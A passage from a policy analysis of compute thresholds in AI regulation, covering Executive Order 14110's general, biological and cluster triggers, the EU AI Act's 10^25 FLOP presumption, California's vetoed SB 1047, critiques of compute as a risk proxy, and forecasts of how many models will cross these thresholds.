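| ESMC 6B | May 2026 | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 | Biohub |

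A law with only the general threshold of 10^26 operations would cover no published biological model. Even Evo 2 was trained with 1/44 of that compute. Companies may have larger models that they haven't disclosed.

Compute is less clearly the right measure for biological models. Epoch AI's work usually centers on compute, but the 2026 report found that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the amount and quality of data, and suggested that compute might matter even less for misuse. The most compute-intensive specialized models, such as those that predict protein structure, use about a tenth as much compute as the top protein language models, so a threshold that catches the language models can miss powerful specialized tools.

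Modifications that take little compute are a further problem. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals and plants) out of the training data. When they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. They warn, however, that further training on a specific task might undo this protection. Anyone can download Evo 2, and adding the missing ability might take far less than 10^23 operations. The person who made the model more dangerous might therefore never have had to report under the trigger, even though the original developers would have.

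Reports from the original developers would still have been useful, because few of them publish anything about risk. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, 2.5 percent of the models have a documented risk assessment, and most of those are frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, 1.4 percent of the biological models have any documented safeguards.

### The cluster trigger

The order defined a reportable cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that machines can be connected through other machines, so if the first has a fast link to the second, and the second to the third, all three belong to the cluster. Network speed matters because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results,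 and slow links leave them idle.

Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The trigger therefore corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a more realistic rate for training, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the general model threshold in about a month:

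10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Some runs are less efficient. BioMap and Tsinghua trained xTrimoPGLM-100B on 768 A100 chips between January 18 and June 30, 2023. If the chips ran the whole time, they averaged about 18 percent of their top speed. At that rate, the 29 days would become 64 days.

A company with a smaller cluster can reach the same total by training for longer. About 11,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach 10^26 operations in nine months, which Epoch AI thinks is about the longest run that makes economic sense. The cluster trigger therefore gave the government a list of only those who could train a reportable model quickly, leaving out many who would need more time.

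The cluster trigger did not help find biological models, because clusters far too small to report could train models that crossed the biological trigger of 10^23 operations. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of 100 H100s would reach that total in 29 days, and a cluster just large enough to report would reach it in 42 minutes. Basecamp Research trained the largest EDEN model on 1,008 chips of the H100's generation, about one percent of the number needed to trigger a report.

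The count of 100,000 chips depends on how chip speed is measured, which the order did not specify. A chip works faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, and the H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Chipmakers also quote speeds "with sparsity", meaning the chip skips multiplications by zero. If two of every four parameters are zero, the H100's rated speed doubles again. Developers rarely train this way, because they would have to keep half of the parameters at zero while the rest change.

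| Number format | H100 operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | about 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | about 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | about 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | about 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |

A company with 30,000 H100s could thus have been either over the threshold or at less than a third of it. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the fastest format on the chip's data sheet, while "for training AI" supports using the formats that developers actually train in. In 2023 that usually meant 16 bits without sparsity, although some developers have since done part of their training in 8 bits. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also falls with each new generation. A cluster of A100s, the H100's predecessor, would have needed about 320,000.

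### What the Commerce Department proposed to change

The reporting rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 would have had owners measure a cluster's speed "without sparsity". That rules out the 25,000-chip reading, but BIS didn't name a number format, so the trigger could still mean either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s.

A note in the rule specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does in chipmakers' data sheets and the 6ND formula. Without the note, an owner might have counted each pair as one operation, halved the cluster's calculated speed and avoided reporting until the cluster had 200,000 chips.

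BIS also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It gave no reason, but common data-center links run at 100, 200 or 400 gigabits per second, so the change would have excluded clusters with 200-gigabit links and kept those with the faster links typical of new training clusters. But the rule was also broader than the order in one way, because it no longer required the machines to be in a single data center. An owner could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two nearby buildings if the connection between them was fast enough.

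BIS left the biological threshold to a separate survey, for which it gave no date. The rule's definition of "company" included academic institutions and research centers, which would have removed the doubt about whether the order covered them. But without the biological threshold, none of their biological models came close to triggering the rule.

### Since the order

Lawmakers reused the cluster trigger at least once, in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which defined a computing cluster with the same figures of 100 gigabits and 10^20 operations per second. The bill would have required operators to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a model that it covered. The order instead required operators to report their own hardware to the government.

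Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), an overview for Congress updated on November 16, identifies no federal successor to the 10^23 threshold. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a hackathon project that examined 14 American policies in April, concluded that nothing equivalent had replaced the order. Trump's Executive Order 14292 did renew another of the earlier order's biological provisions, a condition on federal research funding concerning synthetic DNA screening, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

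Federal policy has since concentrated on that screening. By spring 2026 Congress had its first serious bipartisan bill to make it mandatory, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). On November 5 the White House released a policy that requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers. A separate July 2026 White House policy on dangerous biological research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries.

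Screening has an advantage over a compute threshold because a supplier can check any order, whether the design came from Evo 2, a small specialized tool or a person. But it works only if the supplier can recognize a dangerous sequence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current tools could miss new ones designed with AI.

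## 2023 to 2024: the European Union draws its line at 10^25

The European Union nearly adopted the same compute threshold as the United States. On November 28, 2023, four weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Spain, which was chairing the Council of member governments, circulated draft rules for general-purpose AI models. That draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold for the strictest duties at 10^26 FLOP. A leaked draft of December 7, which Kutterer (2024) used in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, set it at 10^25.

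### How negotiators reached 10^25

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 regulated AI much as EU law regulates other products, with the strictest rules for risky uses. It asked companies that supplied models only to cooperate with the businesses building on them. The member governments' position, agreed in December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, also focused on risky uses. Kutterer points out that a provider could have avoided those rules by forbidding the risky uses in its terms. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 went much further and imposed duties on providers of all foundation models, whatever the model's size.

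Spain and the Parliament then proposed two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Google (2023) objected that thresholds for size, users, compute or data would fail to identify risk, because risk depends on how people use a model. The law professor Hacker (2023) took the opposite side in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, arguing that developers should have duties too, because otherwise the businesses that use a model must fix the same problem a thousand times when its developer could fix it once. This is a good argument for regulating models, but it doesn't answer Google's objection that a compute threshold might pick out the wrong ones.

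The talks stalled on November 10, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis 2023). Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, attributed the refusal to the three countries' wish to spare their own AI companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, the German and French representatives wanted no regulation of general-purpose models at all, and the dispute threatened the whole Act. On December 1, Stanford CRFM (2023) suggested a compromise without a compute threshold. The stricter duties would begin once a model had shown significant impact in society, which means people would already be using it.

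IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators had agreed provisional terms for general-purpose models by early on December 7. They completed the deal the next day. The final round lasted 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023).

Kutterer reports that compute entered the talks late and that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The lowest is about a three-hundredth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. *Recital 111*, published by the European Commission, gives the lawmakers' reasons. It calls compute one of the "relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one, but doesn't explain why they chose 10^25.

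The Act's definitions suggest a reason for the lower threshold. Both drafts reserved the stricter tier for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence, but at 10^26 the presumption would probably have covered none of them. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is a fifth of the November threshold of 10^26 and twice the December threshold of 10^25. Consistent with this, the European Commission explains in its question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies develop and which cost tens of millions of euros each to train.

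The threshold also affected few companies at first. Two days after the deal, Hacker believed that only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Neither named model was European, which may have made 10^25 easier for France and Germany to accept, though this is a guess. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model with an official figure above 10^25, Inflection-2, and listed three others that outsiders had estimated to exceed it: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5.

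Hacker thought the threshold should have been lower still, at 10^24. That would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which were already on the market and which he believed posed systemic risks. He cited an estimate by The Future Society, a nonprofit, that complying would cost the developer of such a model about 1 percent of its total development costs. But a threshold of 10^24 could also cover many startups, because they can afford to rent the chips for a run of that size, which costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

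### How the classification works

The Act's Chapter V covers only general-purpose models. Article 3, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines these as models that display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model trained purely on DNA would probably not qualify, however much compute its training used, so the Act has no real counterpart to the American threshold for biological models.

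Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities" that could affect the Union's market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. High-impact capabilities match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Kutterer calls this structure tautological. She also notes that most of the dangers OpenAI listed for GPT-4, from disinformation to the spread of weapons, had already appeared in its smaller predecessors. Read literally, the definition could therefore exclude many of the risks people worried about, because few are specific to the most capable models.

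Under Article 51, a model belongs in the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes, without prior assessment, that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A model below the threshold can have them too, and its provider then has the same duties. But Article 51 names no benchmark or score, and Heim and Koessler considered compute the most concrete of the Act's criteria. They would have preferred "operations", the American order's term, to "floating point operations", so that developers who switched to integer arithmetic would still be covered.

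Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that its model will meet it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that companies are expected to know early under the Act, because they allocate compute before training. The deadline may therefore pass long before training ends.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate this claim, and if the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the stricter class. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

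Kutterer compares this procedure to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a company must go to court to contest its designation. She suspects that lawmakers allowed a rebuttal because they knew so little about the systemic risks of highly capable models. The rebuttal should become easier to make as the frontier advances. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP could match the best models of 2023, but its developer would need much better methods than competitors use to match those of 2026.

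The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, these begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. Others include the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can do, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

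Spain's November draft would have put a model in the stricter class if it had a significant impact on the EU market, and would have presumed such an impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. In the final Act, that figure is only one of the considerations in Annex XIII for the Commission to weigh when deciding whether to designate a model. A small but very popular model therefore stays out of the stricter class unless its abilities match those of the leading models or the Commission designates it.

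A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the class and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Under the American reporting rules, by contrast, the Defense Production Act kept companies' reports confidential.

### Duties and dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Following an approved code of practice is one way to show compliance. Open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties, but Hacker notes that the systemic-risk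 duties apply to them in full.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on August 2, 2026, which Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) gave as the deadline for compliance. The original Act set a later deadline, August 2, 2027, for models already on the market when the duties began.

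In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Much of the amendment concerns high-risk AI systems, for which technical standards were running late. The European Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52, so the threshold and the procedure have not changed since 2024.

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It has drafted a procedure that would let it urgently keep a model off the market if it found preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Executive Order 14110 gave the American government no comparable power over a model it considered unsafe.

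### Why Heim and Koessler chose compute as the first filter

Heim and Koessler published their paper in August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force. They compare training compute with ten other measures, and the table shows their ratings for six of the eleven.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
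| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Tests of capabilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, which they call a "first-pass ranking". They don't rate training compute as the best guide to risk, but it ranks first overall because it does well on everything else, while each alternative has at least one serious weakness as a first filter. A developer can prune a model's parameters without making it much weaker. Capability tests can miss an ability because of small changes in wording. The number of users is no guide to the risk from a model stolen before release. Effective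 compute adjusts training compute for better methods, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it.

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, so they would attach only inexpensive and provisional duties to it: notification, tests, a risk assessment, and a few precautions that the company can drop if the tests go well. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. Copyright and privacy problems arise in models of every size, and discrimination in hiring depends largely on how an employer uses the model.

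Heim and Koessler also recommend a higher threshold where the duties are stricter, other things being equal. The two governments did the reverse, since the American order required only reports but had a higher threshold than the AI Act, which requires companies to reduce risks. Heim and Koessler nevertheless thought that both laws mostly fit their approach. They expected the EU's codes of practice to vary the safeguards according to test results, and they approved of the provider's right to rebut the presumption. Without those two features, the European threshold would be used for more than they think a compute threshold should be.

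### Above, at or below the frontier

Regulators also have to decide how low to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler described three options relative to the frontier of mid-2024, when the largest known training runs used a few times 10^25 operations.

A threshold above the frontier, at 10^26 or more, covers only models larger than any that exist. Heim and Koessler consider these the most important models to cover, and the threshold creates unnecessary work for hardly any company. But it leaves out every existing model, including any that is already dangerous.

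A threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, makes sense if today's best models may already show warning signs. Some developers had tested their own models and reported no dangerous capabilities, but a government might want to check those results and make sure the other developers ran tests too. A threshold at this level requires more companies to do testing, and some will find that their models are harmless.

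A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25, below the frontier, is least likely to miss a dangerous model, but it creates the most needless work for companies and for the regulator that must check their reports. Heim and Koessler thought this choice might become reasonable if society adapted too slowly to more capable models.

The American threshold was higher than the training compute of any existing model, so OpenAI would not have had to report GPT-4 even if it had turned out to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler think such a choice is justified only if the regulator believes that no current model is a concern, even after later improvements. This condition is hard to meet, because GPT-4 was only about a factor of five below the threshold, and improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as at least a fivefold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators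 could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower, which in this case would have given the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The European threshold of 10^25 was at the frontier, and it covered GPT-4 as well as its successors. Companies would therefore have to evaluate models that might well prove harmless, although only a handful of large developers were affected at the time. The European threshold was the better choice for a government that didn't yet know whether GPT-4 was dangerous and wanted to find out, while 10^26 was enough for one that only wanted warning about later models.

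Neither threshold has been amended since, but both are now lower relative to the most advanced models. Grok 4, still Epoch AI's largest known training run in September 2026, used about 50 times the compute of the European threshold and five times that of the American one. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, 10^26 is now at the frontier and 10^25 is below it. They read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to whichever models are most advanced at a given time, which would oblige the Commission to keep moving the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. At that time, the Commission had not committed to moving the threshold.

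## 2024: California's vetoed bill and the dispute over compute as a sign of risk

In February 2024, three months after Executive Order 14110, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have put the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into California law. The order only required reports, but the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers of "covered models" to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Because these duties were heavy, the definition of a covered model mattered a lot,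 and Wiener changed it several times.

### From similar performance to a $100 million test

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. A model that fell short on one benchmark still counted if its general capability was similar. A developer that matched one of these large models with much less compute would therefore have had the same duties.

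The words "in 2024" could be read as limiting the compute test to models trained that year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), they had been left in the definition by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove them. The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the words again, but with a clearer purpose. The second test now covered a model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match or beat one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

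The clause fixed a level of ability instead of an amount of compute. If better methods had later let developers reach that level with a third of the operations, the bill would have covered models from about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, without amendment. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous as algorithms improve, and the clause dealt with this weakness.

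On its own, such a clause would eventually cover many harmless models, because ordinary models catch up with the best models of earlier years. The early versions of the bill therefore included an exemption, called a "limited duty exemption" in the April text. A developer could claim it if the new model scored lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked hazardous abilities, and was no more capable overall. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury.

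The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 with the performance clause still in it. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the clause would eventually cover smaller models too. In June, Wiener removed the clause and added a condition that the training compute also cost more than $100 million at market prices. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said at a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

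Some supporters of the bill were dismayed. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that a model now had to meet both of two conditions to be covered, where either had previously been enough. The earlier bill would have grown stricter as methods improved, but the new one would grow weaker as computing got cheaper. He expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million before the year was out. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still treated the two figures as roughly equivalent.

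Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million already bought 1.4 × 10^26, so the dollar figure would have replaced 10^26 as the real threshold almost at once. If prices then fell in line with the 49 percent yearly improvement that Epoch AI finds in chips, the same money would buy about 4.7 × 10^26 operations three years later, and somewhat more after the bill's adjustment for inflation. Mowshowitz hoped the practical effect would be small, since the largest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a training run. He seems to have been right about the largest models, since Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The change mattered more for cheaper models that might later reach the same abilities.

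The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, considered how the compute threshold could turn out to be wrong. The committee's staff thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm, but that better data and architectures might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of it. They also thought models at 10^26 might prove "completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once far larger models existed. Later versions of the bill would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million condition. If dangerous models became cheaper than that, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them.

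The committee also proposed removing the limited duty exemption, and the final bill doesn't contain it. Other amendments gained some industry support. By late August, the condition for fine-tuned models included a $10 million cost test, and Anthropic had written that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs" (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

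### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he presented a choice between a threshold based on the cost and number of computations and an evaluation of a system's actual risks. He argued that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while a smaller model built for one purpose might be as dangerous, or more so.

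He also thought the bill covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A state could address this complaint by regulating uses instead, but addressing the complaint about dangerous small models would mean extending the bill to more of them.

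Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only law might be warranted if it rested on "empirical evidence and science". But he didn't name a small model that was already dangerous or a measure that should replace compute. His worry about specialized models had some basis in biology, where even the largest published models use a small fraction of 10^26 operations. That was a better reason to amend the bill than to veto it, though, because the veto left both small and large models uncovered.

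The complaint about uses is stronger for some harms than for others. A hospital that relies on a faulty model needs rules whatever the model's size. Wiener's bill was about weapons and cyberattacks, where the user may be a criminal. According to Transformer, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said at Wiener's town hall that such attacks are already illegal and that this doesn't stop a terrorist organization. Safeguards against such misuse have to come from the developer.

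### The case against compute as a sign of risk

The fullest argument against compute thresholds had appeared that July in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, which makes a fixed number a bad choice. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter companion for policymakers, separates the assumption that more compute means more capability from the assumption that more capability means more risk.

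Hooker disputes the first assumption by citing small models that beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, Gemma 27B and Cohere's own Command R 35B. Aya 23 8B, also from Cohere, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has 4.5 percent as many parameters. She also tracked the best models of up to 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Their average score rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in about two years, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one.

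These figures compare parameters, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama took 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much compute as Llama, though it has 22 times as many parameters.

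A fivefold gap still supports Hooker's point. A threshold of 10^24, which Hacker wanted for the European Union, would have covered Falcon and exempted Llama-3 8B, the better model. But Llama-3 8B came out about seven months after Falcon, and Aya 23 came out nearly two years after BLOOM. The comparisons are good evidence that newer methods beat older ones with less compute. A threshold near the frontier depends on compute being a good guide to which models from the same year are the most capable, and the comparisons don't show that it is a poor one.

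Hooker attributes the trend to improvements that add few or no training operations. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data. They train small models on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. They also give finished models search tools or let them reason at length before answering. Her most worrying example is a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Google's Gemini could already handle two million tokens, so a user might supply sensitive biological data that the developer had kept out of training, without changing the count of training operations.

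A new architecture could change the relationship more suddenly. Hooker thinks that today's networks learn rare facts very inefficiently and that something better will probably replace them. She notes that a forecast based on the designs in use before 2012 would have been useless once deep neural networks took over.

Her second argument is that lawmakers can't use scaling laws to justify 10^26 in particular. They would need to know which dangerous abilities appear around that number, but researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Performance on actual tasks often changes irregularly as compute grows. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been far more erratic, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models. Hooker found no justification for 10^25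 or 10^26 in any of the policies that used them.

She adds that some risks do grow with scale. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but these effects appear at sizes far below any legal threshold. In her view, the biological models that had passed the order's lower threshold did not clearly present more risk than earlier ones.

Cohere concentrates on the second assumption, that capability determines risk. Two equally capable models can pose different risks because of what their training data contained, how much safety training they received, and where people use them. Searching a historical archive, for example, is less risky than summarizing patients' clinical notes. The primer compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, which is the same whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

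The analogy works well for accidents but badly for deliberate misuse. An electrician can see where a wire runs, but a developer can't know in advance who will use or steal a model. For misuse, a model's capabilities therefore matter more than the setting its developer intended it for. Safety training is a stronger example, but only while it remains in place, and someone with the model's weights can often remove it cheaply.

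Hooker and Cohere both want to replace fixed thresholds with moving ones. Hooker suggests giving extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index that includes compute and tests chosen for particular risks. She compares this to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income, so it moves with incomes. She argues that fixed limits suit measures like birth weight, which changes little from year to year.

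A percentile would keep the number of audits predictable and would always cover some models already in use. It has two drawbacks as a replacement. Ranking models on tests requires testing all of them, which nobody can do before training. Rank also doesn't measure danger, so a percentile might select only harmless models in one year and leave out several dangerous ones in another.

### Compute as a filter

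The month after the veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gave the usual reply to critics of compute thresholds. The article accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argues that an imperfect proxy is enough for a law. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities, and would restrict a model only if the results justified it. Heim and Koessler also wanted compute as a first filter. They see compute and capability thresholds as complements, so they call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided".

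The filter is meant for what the article calls anticipated risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon gain. The article argues that such abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, since the best language models had consistently been the largest. A government could set the threshold between GPT-4 and the next generation, test every model above it, and raise it if the tests found no such abilities. The article concedes that the filter does little about racial bias or fake sexual images, which need other rules.

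This is a good answer to most objections about false alarms. If a large model turns out to be harmless, because of its safety training or because its developer used compute inefficiently, the company has only paid for some tests. Hooker fears that thresholds penalize models that work in many languages, since each added language takes more compute, but the penalty is small if the only consequence is a test. Transformer argues that without some threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of all of the thousands of new models, which many startups couldn't afford.

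A compute threshold is easier to justify when the law demands little before a model is tested. Executive Order 14110 required only reports. SB 1047 met the condition in part. Kagan described the bill's safeguards as proportional to the risks that a company found, and the ban on release did depend on risk. But every covered model needed a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and yearly audits, even if it passed all its tests. The legislature had removed the limited duty exemption, which would have spared a plainly harmless model most of these requirements. That left the $100 million condition to limit false alarms, and it ensured that only companies with a lot of money would pay for them.

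The filter argument also weakens the complaint that nobody can justify the 10^26 threshold. To justify a law that only requires testing, it is enough to show that dangerous abilities are unlikely to appear first in models below the threshold. A ban would require a stronger claim. Even the weaker claim needs evidence, and in 2024 the main evidence was that the largest models had so far been the best.

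Cohere accepts that a threshold above existing models makes sense for preparing for future risks, but still worries that safety teams will spend their time on hypothetical dangers and neglect present ones such as bias and misinformation. How serious this problem would be depends on how much the tests cost, and neither side gave figures.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

The filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to run the tests that could reveal the danger. Good tests can only correct the filter's mistakes about models above it. Transformer acknowledges that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter would miss, but judges that the extra safety isn't worth the expense. That judgment about costs may be right, but it doesn't resolve Newsom's worry about small models.

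A dangerous small model is less of a worry if the largest models had the dangerous ability first and smaller ones acquired it later through better methods. Regulators could then find the ability in models above the threshold and have some time to extend the rules to smaller ones. This works only if the tests detect the ability, someone has the power to lower the threshold, and that person acts before the smaller models catch up. The article expressly leaves aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

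Distillation shortens the warning, because a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one soon after the large one exists. Cohere also expects some companies to use such methods to keep their training compute low and avoid regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute, and lists distillation and heavier use of compute after training among the ways around a threshold.

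There may be no warning for a small model built for a specialized task, because a large general model won't necessarily show a dangerous biological ability first. Transformer's argument is based on the record of general language models, and it doesn't automatically apply to models trained on DNA or proteins.

To fix the threshold, the article suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, or the compute used when the model runs. It also suggests covering models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as SB 1047 did until June. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", and SB 1047's version would have been awkward to apply, since a developer had to predict a model's benchmark scores before training it. That clause still came closer than the rest of the bill to meeting Newsom's objection, though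 it would have missed many specialized models because it was based on general performance. Wiener had removed it to reassure critics who thought the bill covered too much.

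## 2025: forecasts of how many models would cross, and what happened

Some critics of SB 1047 worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations, but the debate lacked a detailed estimate of how many. Two forecasts came out five weeks apart in the spring of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and 235 by the start of 2030. If either forecast is roughly right, thresholds that lawmakers meant for a few companies' largest models will cover well over a hundred models within a few years.

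### Dividing up the total

Kumar and Manning start with a forecast of the total compute that all developers will use for training each year to 2028. They then estimate what share goes to the largest single run, which gives the size of the biggest model. Finally, they divide the remaining compute among smaller models, following the pattern of sizes in past years, and count how many models exceed each threshold. Their data on past models come from Epoch AI's database.

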